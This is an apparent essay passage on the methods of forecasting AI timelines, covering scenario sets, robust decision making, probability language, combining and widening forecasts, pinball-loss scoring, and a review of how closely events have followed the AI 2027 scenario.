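*AI 2027* describes events by date in much more detail but tells only one main story. Writing it this way required explaining how each development leads to the next, including difficult steps that a scenario made up mostly of outcomes can skip. But a single story doesn't show that a plan that works in it could fail badly in a world with a chip shortage or a war, so *AI 2027* is best used as one of a set of scenarios. It isn't fully independent of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, because Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on *AI 2027*,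 were among the 20 experts the Centre consulted.

### Search for the futures in which a plan fails

Five scenarios can easily miss the combination of assumptions that would make a plan fail. *Robust decision making* uses a computer to search for it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* calls this "running the analysis backward", because analysts begin with a plan instead of a best guess about the future. They run a model with hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions, look for what the failures have in common, improve the plan and repeat the search.

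The earlier three-input model of AC can illustrate this. Suppose a government starts building a team in August 2026 to test the first AC, and the team needs 24 months to get ready. The plan fails if AC arrives before the team is ready. The table gives the number of months until AC under 16 sets of assumptions, with failures in bold. All 16 assume that AC arrives at an uplift of 20.

| Doubling time of AI's contribution | Uplift now: 1.04 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
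|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 31 | **23** | **15** | **9** |
| 5 months | 44 | 33 | **21** | **13** |
| 7 months | 62 | 46 | 30 | **19** |
| 10 months | 89 | 66 | 42 | 27 |

The plan fails in six of the 16 futures. One simple description of the failures is "uplift is at least 2 and doubles its contribution within 5 months", which fits four of them and no other futures. Raising the limit to 7 months catches a fifth failure but adds a false alarm, a future in which the plan succeeds. With thousands of futures and a dozen inputs, analysts use software to find such descriptions, but they still have to choose between catching more failures and raising fewer false alarms.

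The search has produced a scenario worth writing up, in which AI already helps a lot and its contribution is growing quickly. It also suggests a *signpost*, which is an observable event or number, named in advance, that shows which scenario is happening. The government could agree to speed up hiring if a good study finds an uplift of 2 or more.

The government could also change the plan itself. A team that is ready in 12 months fails in only one of the 16 futures.

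Unlike the runs of a Monte Carlo simulation, these 16 futures cover the ranges regardless of how likely each value is, so six failures in 16 does not mean a 38% chance of failure. Adding another column for an uplift of 6 would change the share of failures even if we had learned nothing new about AI. Like a sensitivity analysis, the search also misses any danger that the model leaves out, such as a war or an investment crash.

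In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) applied robust decision making to automation policy. He analysed thousands of possible futures to study how governments can keep the economy growing without making wealth much more unequal, while the US and China compete to deploy AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends the same method for deciding what governments should have ready for an AI emergency. It suggests favouring measures that are useful in many futures, adding cheap protection against the worst ones, and reviewing the choice whenever an agreed signpost appears.

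A computer simulation can't show how officials would behave under pressure. Girven describes two-hour exercises in which people play through one of nine AGI crises. The team has run 52 sessions, totaling more than 1,400 person-hours, or about 13 people per session. Exercises like these can reveal that two departments each expect the other to take charge.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

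The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It argues that AI's future is deeply uncertain, meaning that people don't know the full range of possible outcomes, and that calculating probabilities can't fix this. The Centre for Future Generations considered adding likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

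But readers will form a view of the likelihood anyway, and vivid stories distort it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with an experiment on people, most of whom were professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires an extra event, yet the typical estimate for it was about three times as high. The invasion gave a reason for the break in relations, which made the whole story more believable.

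It's easy to make the same mistake with AI scenarios. "A war over Taiwan cuts off chips and AI progress stalls in 2029" can't be more probable than "AI progress stalls in 2029", even though it may sound more plausible.

Writing more scenarios doesn't necessarily help. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through many scenarios tended to raise the probability of each, until the total was well over 100%. Writing down the probabilities and adding them up at least exposes this error.

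Defenders of scenarios can accept all this and reply that the experiments measured people's probability estimates, not the quality of their plans. A hospital can find out whether it could cope with a failure of its AI systems without knowing how likely the failure is. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* argues that trying to pick the one to three most likely scenarios is often futile, and that planners should instead look for policies that do well in almost all of thousands of scenarios.

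That reply works for finding weaknesses but not for deciding which ones to spend money fixing, because few plans do well in every scenario. Convergence Analysis favours scenarios partly because it thinks AI forecasts are unreliable, but it accepts that when a strategy works in only some futures, planners must judge which futures are likelier. Planners still make that judgement when they decline to give probabilities. For example, a department that prepares equally for all five British scenarios has in effect given them equal weight.

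Still, putting a probability on each British scenario would be a mistake. The scenarios overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so the probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. Detailed scenarios also tend to be improbable, because many things have to turn out as described. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI reaches Take-Off's level of capability, and that each of the other five scores has a 50% chance of being right, given the ones before it. The probability that all six are right is only 1.6%. A minister who heard "1.6%" might ignore very capable AI, even though it had a 50% chance of arriving.

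It makes more sense to give probabilities to the specific events that would change a decision than to whole scenarios. Convergence Analysis recommends using scenarios to find the right questions for forecasters, and Tetlock and the policy researcher Peter Scoblic made a similar proposal in 2020. A comment on *Rebooting AI Governance* describes a more ambitious project, which aims to turn a map of hypotheses about AI into a model that calculates the probability of whole catastrophe scenarios. Convergence Analysis calls that approach relatively fragile because it depends on getting a complicated causal diagram right at the start.

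Often a planner only needs to know whether a probability is above a threshold. Suppose that getting the testing team ready in 12 months instead of 24 costs an extra £10 million, and that having no team ready when AC arrives would cost £100 million. The faster plan is worth the money if there is more than a 10% chance that AC arrives between 12 and 24 months after the start, because only the faster plan would have a team ready then.

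Drawing straight lines between the published percentiles of the August 2026 forecasts gives about a 24% chance of AC in that second year for Kokotajlo, 20% for Halstead and 15% for Lifland. All three assumed no slowdown, so the true chances are probably somewhat lower, but even cutting Lifland's by a third would leave it just above 10%. All three forecasters would therefore choose the faster plan, despite their different median dates.

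## State the forecast and its uncertainty

The choice between a 12-month and a 24-month testing team depended on the chance that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in one particular year. A median alone isn't enough to work out that chance. Other planners will need other parts of the distribution, and the forecaster can't know which, so a useful forecast gives at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It also gives the conditions it assumes, the cruxes that would change it most and the date it was made.

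A forecast should separately state the chance that the milestone never arrives. Without it, readers can't tell whether the median covers every future or only those in which the milestone arrives. LEAP's median of 2050, for example, leaves out futures without AGI, and including them moves the median to about 2057.

### Why the median, the mean and the most likely year differ

Forecasts of arrival dates nearly always have a short early tail and a long late one, because a milestone can't arrive before today but can always take longer. Suppose a milestone is six years away at the expected pace, and progress is equally likely to be twice as fast or half as fast. The milestone would arrive three years early in the fast case and six years late in the slow case.

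Another reason, according to AI Futures Project, is that compute and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later years, so any progress still needed then will take longer. A year of disappointing progress might therefore make its forecasters less certain.

A common curve with this shape is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. If the median wait is $m$ and the bell curve has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

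$$\text{most likely wait} = m\,e^{-\sigma^2} \qquad \text{mean wait} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

With a median wait of four years and $\sigma = 1$, the most likely wait is 1.5 years and the mean is 6.6. Counting from January 2027, a journalist could accurately report this forecast as mid-2028, the start of 2031 or August 2033, depending on whether they used the most likely wait, the median or the mean. The milestone has only a 16% chance of arriving by mid-2028.

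The mean is the least useful of the three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the raw answers from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. One question asked how long it would be until there was a 90% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 50 years, and the mean was 457,000 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which Toby Ord describes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has the same shape. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then. The median was 2030, four years away, and the 90th percentile was after 2050. Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like "between three and five". He thinks "no idea when" would be a better summary, though it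 leaves out some of the information in the forecast.

### How a forecast became a four-year delay

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, with Kokotajlo's at 2028 and Eli Lifland's at 2031. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly a one-in-five chance of progress going that fast.

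Many people remembered only the year in the title. After AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the "timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, The Guardian and several other outlets had compared the year previously considered most likely with a date from the new model. That date also came from Lifland's inputs, the default on the group's website, rather than Kokotajlo's. One reader complained of a "4 year delay from 2027 to 2031" and said they trusted the group less because of it. If we compare Kokotajlo's old and new medians for AGI, his forecast had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

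The date on the website was a fourth kind of number, the model's output when every input is set to its median. This can differ a lot from the median of the simulations. Suppose a milestone is three years away without roadblocks, and each of three independent roadblocks has a 30% chance of adding five years. The median for each roadblock is no delay, so the model's output is three years. But the chance of avoiding all three is only 34%, so the median of the simulations is eight years.

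Ord warned that when 2027 passed without incident, people would dismiss everyone associated with the date. But in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 after all. Readers who had already dismissed the group as wrong about 2027 were poorly prepared to understand the new forecast.

### Widen the forecast for errors in the model

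People tend to make their ranges too narrow. In late 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI would beat in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) pointed out in *forecasting ai 2025 update* that the answers were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the truth, whatever it was. An answer of "0 to 100%" would have been safe. He saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey, though his readers weren't professional forecasters. A forecasting model's range can also be too narrow, because it includes only the uncertainty that somebody put into the model.

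A simple way to correct this is to mix the model's distribution with a broader one. If $w$ is the chance that the model is roughly right, the published probability for each date is

$$w \times \text{model's probability} + (1-w) \times \text{fallback probability}$$

The fallback is what the forecaster would believe if the model were useless. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead lowered the AI Futures Model's chance of AC from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. A weighted average gives the same results if the model gets 80% of the weight and the fallback, with a 20% chance of AC by 2030 and 40% by 2035, gets the rest. Halstead didn't do it this way, but writing the adjustment like this gives critics something specific to dispute. Someone who thinks the fallback's 40% is far too low should want a smaller cut to the 2035 forecast.

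Lifland made a larger adjustment in December 2025, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He cited his experience with the group's previous model, which had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He had published 2030 instead because he suspected undiscovered mistakes, and by December he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He allowed less for mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

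One success isn't much of a track record, especially when it is measured against a later forecast and not an event. By the same standard, the December adjustment looks worse. *q1 2026 timelines update* reports that in April Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AC both moved about a year and a half earlier, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. By August Lifland's median was January 2030, earlier than the model's December estimate before he adjusted it.

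The part of the adjustment for data shortages is easier to defend than the part for unknown mistakes, because the model left data shortages out and a reader can argue about how long they would last. Lifland also made adjustments in the other direction. The model omits the automation of chip design and production, so he raised the chance that superintelligence would follow AC within three years from 43% to 60%. AI Futures Project reports that his median for AC was a year and a half later than the model's, but his median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier.

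An unknown mistake could make the forecast too early or too late. People who plan a long project usually forget steps and rarely invent unnecessary ones, which is some reason to expect delays. But the biggest surprise since then was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, which suggested that the forecasting model had underestimated the pace of progress. Allowing for unknown mistakes should therefore widen both the early and late sides of the distribution.

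Adjustments can also bring back the intuitions that the model was meant to limit. Lifland guessed that, after accounting for different inputs, his biggest remaining disagreement with Kokotajlo about AC was what AI Futures Project calls "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to AC in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt that it would take longer. Intuition may deserve some weight, but readers should be able to see how much it got. They can do so if forecasters publish the model's answer, the adjusted answer and the reason for each change, and they can later check whether the adjustments helped.

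### Combine forecasts that disagree

Suppose three models give a milestone an 80%, 50% and 10% chance of arriving within four years. If they seem equally credible, the natural way to combine them is to average the probabilities, which gives about 47%. You can also average their medians. If the forecasts are lognormal with $\sigma = 0.8$, the medians are about 2, 4 and 11 years, which average 5.7. Averaging the 10th and 90th percentiles in the same way produces a complete forecast.

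| Method | Chance within 4 years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 47% | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 18 years |
| Average the dates | 33% | 2.0 years | 5.7 years | 16 years |

Averaging the dates makes an early arrival look much less likely because the slowest model has a large influence on the average. If that model's median were 100 years instead of 11, the average of the medians would rise to 35 years, while the average chance within four years would fall only to 43%. If its probability of "never" were 60%, it would have no median to average. Averaging probabilities also keeps the full disagreement between the models, so it gives a range that is wider at both ends.

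Averaging probabilities barely distinguishes between small ones. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give 1% and 10%, for an average of 5.5%. If the first changes to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the average is still 5.05%. An alternative is to convert the probabilities to odds, take their geometric mean and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 3.2% and 1.0% for the two pairs. For the three models it gives 43%, so the choice of method hardly matters there. But a single forecast of 0% makes the whole result zero. Many of the survey's respondents were that extreme in most years, so Adamczewski couldn't use this method and took the median probability instead, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement.

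For most AI forecasts, averaging probabilities is the safest default. The weights needn't be equal. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the three models give 57%. The forecaster should publish each model's answer next to the average, because an average of 47% could also come from three models that all give 47%, and a planner would treat that case very differently.

### When agreement is evidence

If several methods give the same date, it is tempting to narrow the range. How much to narrow it depends on whether the methods would be wrong for the same reasons. If $n$ estimates each have an error with standard deviation $s$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average has a standard deviation of

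$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging three independent estimates, each with an error of two years, reduces the error to about 1.2 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has an error of 1.9 years, so the second and third estimates add almost no precision.

The methods behind the November forecast of SAR show how to look for such links. Two of them assume that AI caused Anthropic's speed-up: the simulations that the group filtered to match METR's finding, and the extrapolation of uplift per point on the capabilities index. If nostalgebraist is right that the speed-up came mainly from reasoning training, both fail. The extrapolation of research taste would still hold, because it needs only the recent pace to continue.

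Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes a different shared assumption, that performance on tests carries over to real work. He converted scores on the capabilities index into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, and Naam thinks the gap is growing. If he is right, forecasts based on the index and on METR's tasks are both too early, and their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate.

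A forecast based on revenue wouldn't have this fault, since customers pay for real work, but other factors could distort it, such as price changes and the share of compute a company devotes to customers. So agreement between a revenue forecast and a test-based forecast is stronger evidence than agreement between forecasts based on two sets of tests, provided the forecaster chose the inputs for each before seeing the other's result. In August the group disclosed that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift inputs, so his methods weren't fully separate.

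### How broad should a forecast be?

Ord argues that almost nobody should have "short" or "long" timelines. Informed people disagree so much, he says, that anyone with a narrow range must believe that equally informed peers rarely see things more clearly than they do. Most of those peers also have broad distributions themselves. Each of the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023 had at least 50 years between its 10th and 90th percentiles. Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

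Kokotajlo's distribution gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Ord concludes that someone who planned only for the most likely term would probably be planning for the wrong one. He also argues that officials should not choose whichever credible date suits them, and compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Nor should they wait for certainty, because it will probably come too late for them to do much.

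Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival. He also wants people who work on AI safety to do more work that takes a long time to produce results, such as founding a research field. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. A later arrival would also mean different politicians, perhaps different leading companies and a stronger Chinese chip industry, so plans that depend on today's arrangements would work less well.

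The 80% figure depends heavily on Ord's distribution. Under Kokotajlo's distribution at the time, which had a median of 2030, the same book would keep less than half its value. Someone can also accept a broad distribution and still prepare mainly for the early dates, because fewer people are ready for them and a world that resembles today's is easier to plan for. Mowshowitz's compromise fits the November evidence better. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival allows, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

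The case against broad timelines is that forecasters can give a wide range instead of thinking the question through. AI Futures Project argues that most experts haven't thought deeply about when AGI will arrive, and cites the fact that their answers change with how the question is asked. If so, some of the disagreement among experts comes from confusion, and widening a forecast to match it doesn't improve the forecast. Ord's argument from disagreement works only if the other people have studied the question about as carefully as the forecaster has.

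Two people could publish Ord's exact percentiles for different reasons. One has a late tail because she thinks there is a 30% chance that AI needs a breakthrough, and an early tail because AI might automate its own research. The other has a wide range only because experts disagree. A good way to tell them apart is to ask what they would publish if METR found no further acceleration at Anthropic next year, because only the first could work out an answer from her reasons.

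Carlini's survey suggests that overconfidence is more common than underconfidence, so a broad range is a sensible starting point for anyone who hasn't studied the drivers of AI progress. People who have studied them may be able to justify a narrower range, but they should be able to name the evidence that rules out the years they exclude. Even a very broad forecast should change in response to news. It can also be definite enough to act on, since a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years is enough to justify expensive preparations.

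### Words for probability

Many forecasts don't state a probability. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely" to arrive in 2026–2027. A month later he wrote that something similar would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". "Most likely" and "possibly" could describe the same probability or very different ones. Redwood Research had the same trouble interpreting Anthropic's later prediction of powerful AI, because "we expect" suggests a probability above 50% but the company never gave a figure.

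Some organisations have tried to solve this by giving each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. The table compares the scales used by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, and by the American intelligence agencies.

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
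| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". Most readers don't know either scale, and those who know one can misread a report that uses the other.

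The intelligence scale grew out of a misunderstanding. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, meant about 65%, but learned by chance that a senior official had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

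Publishing a scale that defines phrases like "very likely" doesn't fully stop readers from misinterpreting them. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed volunteers sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the phrases conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the official values, with "very likely" well below the official 90%, and many made this error even with the official table available. They were more accurate when the sentence itself included the numbers. A forecaster who wants to write "likely" should write "likely (70%)".

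### A bad forecast and its repair

Here is a typical bad forecast:

> We expect human-level AI by around 2030.

It doesn't define human-level AI, and "expect" could mean a median, a most likely year or a hope. "Around 2030" leaves room to claim success in 2033. Nor does it give any conditions, or a date that would let readers judge whether it is still current. An invented repair, for the narrower milestone of AC, might read:

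> This forecast, dated 5 December 2026, uses data to November. An Automated Coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has arrived when two thirds of the engineers at one such company say in a survey that they would make that choice for the company. There is a 10% chance that this happens by June 2027, 50% by March 2029 and 90% by 2050. The remaining 10% includes a 3% chance that it never happens. These figures assume no legal limit on AI research, industry-wide pause, war over Taiwan or collapse in investment. Allowing for all four lowers the chance by March 2029 to 45%. The model alone gave 58% by March 2029, and the forecast is lower because the model leaves out data shortages. The forecast depends most on whether Anthropic's progress is still accelerating in mid-2027. If it isn't (40% likely), the chance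 by March 2029 falls to 35%. If it is, the chance rises to 60%.

The probabilities under the two answers to the crux average to 50%, as they must. The full forecast is too long for a headline, but a shorter version can still give two points instead of one, as Adamczewski recommends for the researchers' survey: "A one-in-ten chance by mid-2027, and a one-in-ten chance of waiting until after 2050." This version is less likely to be mistaken for a prediction of 2029.

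## Score the forecast and revise it

Nobody can score a forecast for 2029 until the milestone arrives or the year has passed, and by then most decisions that relied on it have been made. A forecaster who names at least one signpost in advance for each critical uncertainty can check much sooner whether the drivers are developing as expected.

A signpost needs a number that somebody is likely to publish, a date, and a range. If the range runs from the forecaster's 10th percentile to the 90th, a result outside it counts as a surprise, because results should fall outside it only one time in five. The ranges and chances in this table are invented, and all are for 2027.

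| Critical uncertainty | Signpost | Expected | What a surprise would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help with AI research | Anthropic's pace of progress, compared with its pace before October 2025 | 1.6x to 4x | Below: the speed-up was temporary. Above: the feedback loop is getting stronger |
| Supply of compute | Growth in a leading company's total compute | 2.5x to 5x | Below: the slowdown expected in 2028 or 2029 has come early |
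| Skills that are hard to check | Share of AI-designed tests that expert evaluators find useful | 0% to 25% | Above: judgement is catching up with coding |
| A missing breakthrough | Share of a human training method's gain that AI achieves with a method of its own | 10% to 60% | Above: AI may be able to find the breakthrough itself |
| Regulation | A binding US limit on compute for AI research | 15% chance | "Yes": switch to the forecast for a slowdown |
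| War over Taiwan | A month without shipments of advanced chips | 4% chance | "Yes": switch to the forecast for a chip shortage |

The baseline for the third signpost is zero. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations in November 2026, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

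As with a crux, the forecaster should also write down what the forecast would become after each surprise.

Signposts can fail because the measure changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks that lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. Five weeks later METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made the 50% horizons of strong models too long (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). Forecasters should therefore name the version of the test in each signpost and specify what happens if the publisher replaces it.

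The measure can also be a poor choice from the start. *AI 2027* predicted how prominent AI would become, as measured by a public survey, and this prediction was its biggest error. Lifland and colleagues wonder whether they picked the wrong measure, because AI seems much more prominent than a year ago even though the survey shows no change.

### Score a set of percentiles

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If they forecast percentiles, one outcome in five should fall below their 20th percentile and one in five above their 80th. But a forecaster can be calibrated with ranges too wide to be useful, so a good score also rewards narrow ranges.

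The *pinball loss* does both. If a forecaster gives $q$ as the percentile $\tau$ (0.8 for the 80th) and the outcome is $y$, then

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

A lower score is better. For the 80th percentile, each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast $q$ adds 0.8 to the score, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.2. Raising $q$ slightly therefore reduces the expected score, per unit, by 0.8 times the chance that the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.2 times the chance that it is lower. These effects cancel when the chance of a higher outcome is 20%, so the forecaster expects the best score by giving an honest 80th percentile. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

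In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits an easily scored forecast she made on 14 January 2026. She predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any AI would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, her median 24 and her 80th percentile about 40. The best model when she made the forecast had a horizon of about five hours.

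METR's latest figure is about a working week, or 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, as Faisal reported. It makes sense to measure the errors in doublings, because going from 20 to 40 hours is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. The outcome is 1.42 doublings above Cotra's 20th percentile, 0.74 above her median and level with her 80th percentile. Her total loss is

$$0.2 \times 1.42 + 0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.65$$

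The number is hard to interpret without another forecast to compare it with. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. The table uses 100 hours as the median for this guess and compares it with her old median of 24. It includes three possible values for the true horizon because ErnestScribbler calculated a possible error of 2.3-fold in either direction.

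| True horizon | Loss for a median of 24 hours | Loss for a median of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | 0.23 | 1.26 |
| 40 hours | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| 92 hours | 0.97 | 0.06 |

We can't yet tell which of Cotra's two forecasts was better. If METR's central figure is right, the old one scores better, even though she had decided it was much too low. If the true figure is at the top of METR's range, the new one scores much better. The year also has almost four weeks left, and at the current pace the horizon would reach about 52 hours by 31 December. The treatment of failed human attempts matters too. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, taking them into account raises horizons by 28–47%, which would put the latest figure at 51 to 59 hours, above Cotra's 80th percentile.

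The errors in 2026 were smaller than they might have been because some forecasters had wider ranges. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a forecaster who wanted a precise answer needed a test with more long tasks.

Cotra's median was low mainly because she didn't know which trend to trust. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, doubling every seven months gives 18 hours by the end of 2026, and doubling every four months gives 48. She chose a number between them, closer to 18.

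### Who expected what

Todd made the same mistake. In October 2026 he reviewed his predictions from the previous 18 months. Some were informal statements in a March 2025 article, and others were forecasts he made that August as a member of the LEAP panel, so he could compare himself with experts, superforecasters and the public. He also included published forecasts from AI researchers and company leaders.

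| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
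| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, but only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

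He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also thought about test scores in percentage points. A score that is growing exponentially takes about as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a test with a low score can be closer to being solved than it looks.

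Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were accurate, and at least one was too high. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The survey was also about right on RE-Bench, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, respondents expected 88% and AI reached 81%.

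Older studies support Todd better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI's scores on several language and mathematics tests, and that superforecasters underestimated them most. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on tests but overestimated growth in compute. If AI did better than expected with less compute than expected, forecasters must have underestimated how much ability AI gains from each unit of compute. That suggests they underestimated progress in algorithms, data and training methods, which are also the drivers that outsiders find hardest to measure.

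Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

### How fast the world is moving through *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave dates and numbers for many events, so its authors can estimate how the pace of real events compares with the scenario's. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, so on this measure events moved at a third of the predicted speed.

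*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) combined many such comparisons and put the overall pace of events at about 65% of the scenario's. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

Revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, and according to Todd, Anthropic's rate was around $65 billion. Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones, close to the predicted six. Security was one of the misses. The scenario's leading company could already keep out cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees, but the authors don't think Anthropic or OpenAI can. The authors also estimated in February that nobody had yet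 trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, from a year earlier, though they were very unsure.

The overall percentage depends a lot on grading choices. Averaging over categories gives 65%, averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. METR's time horizon was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. In August the forecasters also dropped some old predictions, including those for test scores in mid-2025. One of these was for SWE-bench Verified, where the score reached 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%, so part of the rise from 65% may come from leaving such results out.

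Second Thoughts, an AI newsletter, made the more serious objection that AI's uplift to AI research was at only 17% of the predicted level in the February grading, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like test scores and data-centre construction. The objection is strong because uplift drives the story's later chapters. But much of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift at the *start* of the story. And in November, METR's report on Anthropic implied an AI speed-up ahead of the scenario, so uplift may now be one of the best measures, though it looked the worst in February.

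Naam's objection to METR-based forecasts also applies to the scenario. The scenario's time horizons at 80% success are more than 110 times as long as those in the data from inside OpenAI and Google, though the scenario's tasks are tidier.

A pace of 75% is also a better result than it sounds, because the authors' median forecasts were later than the dates in the story. If that pace holds, AI progress will be slower than in the story Lifland helped write but faster than his median forecast.

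Readers also shouldn't grade the story's details as if its authors had expected each of them. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the fictional AI adopts. If a story contains ten details with a 20% chance each, about eight should turn out wrong.

### What hindsight can't settle

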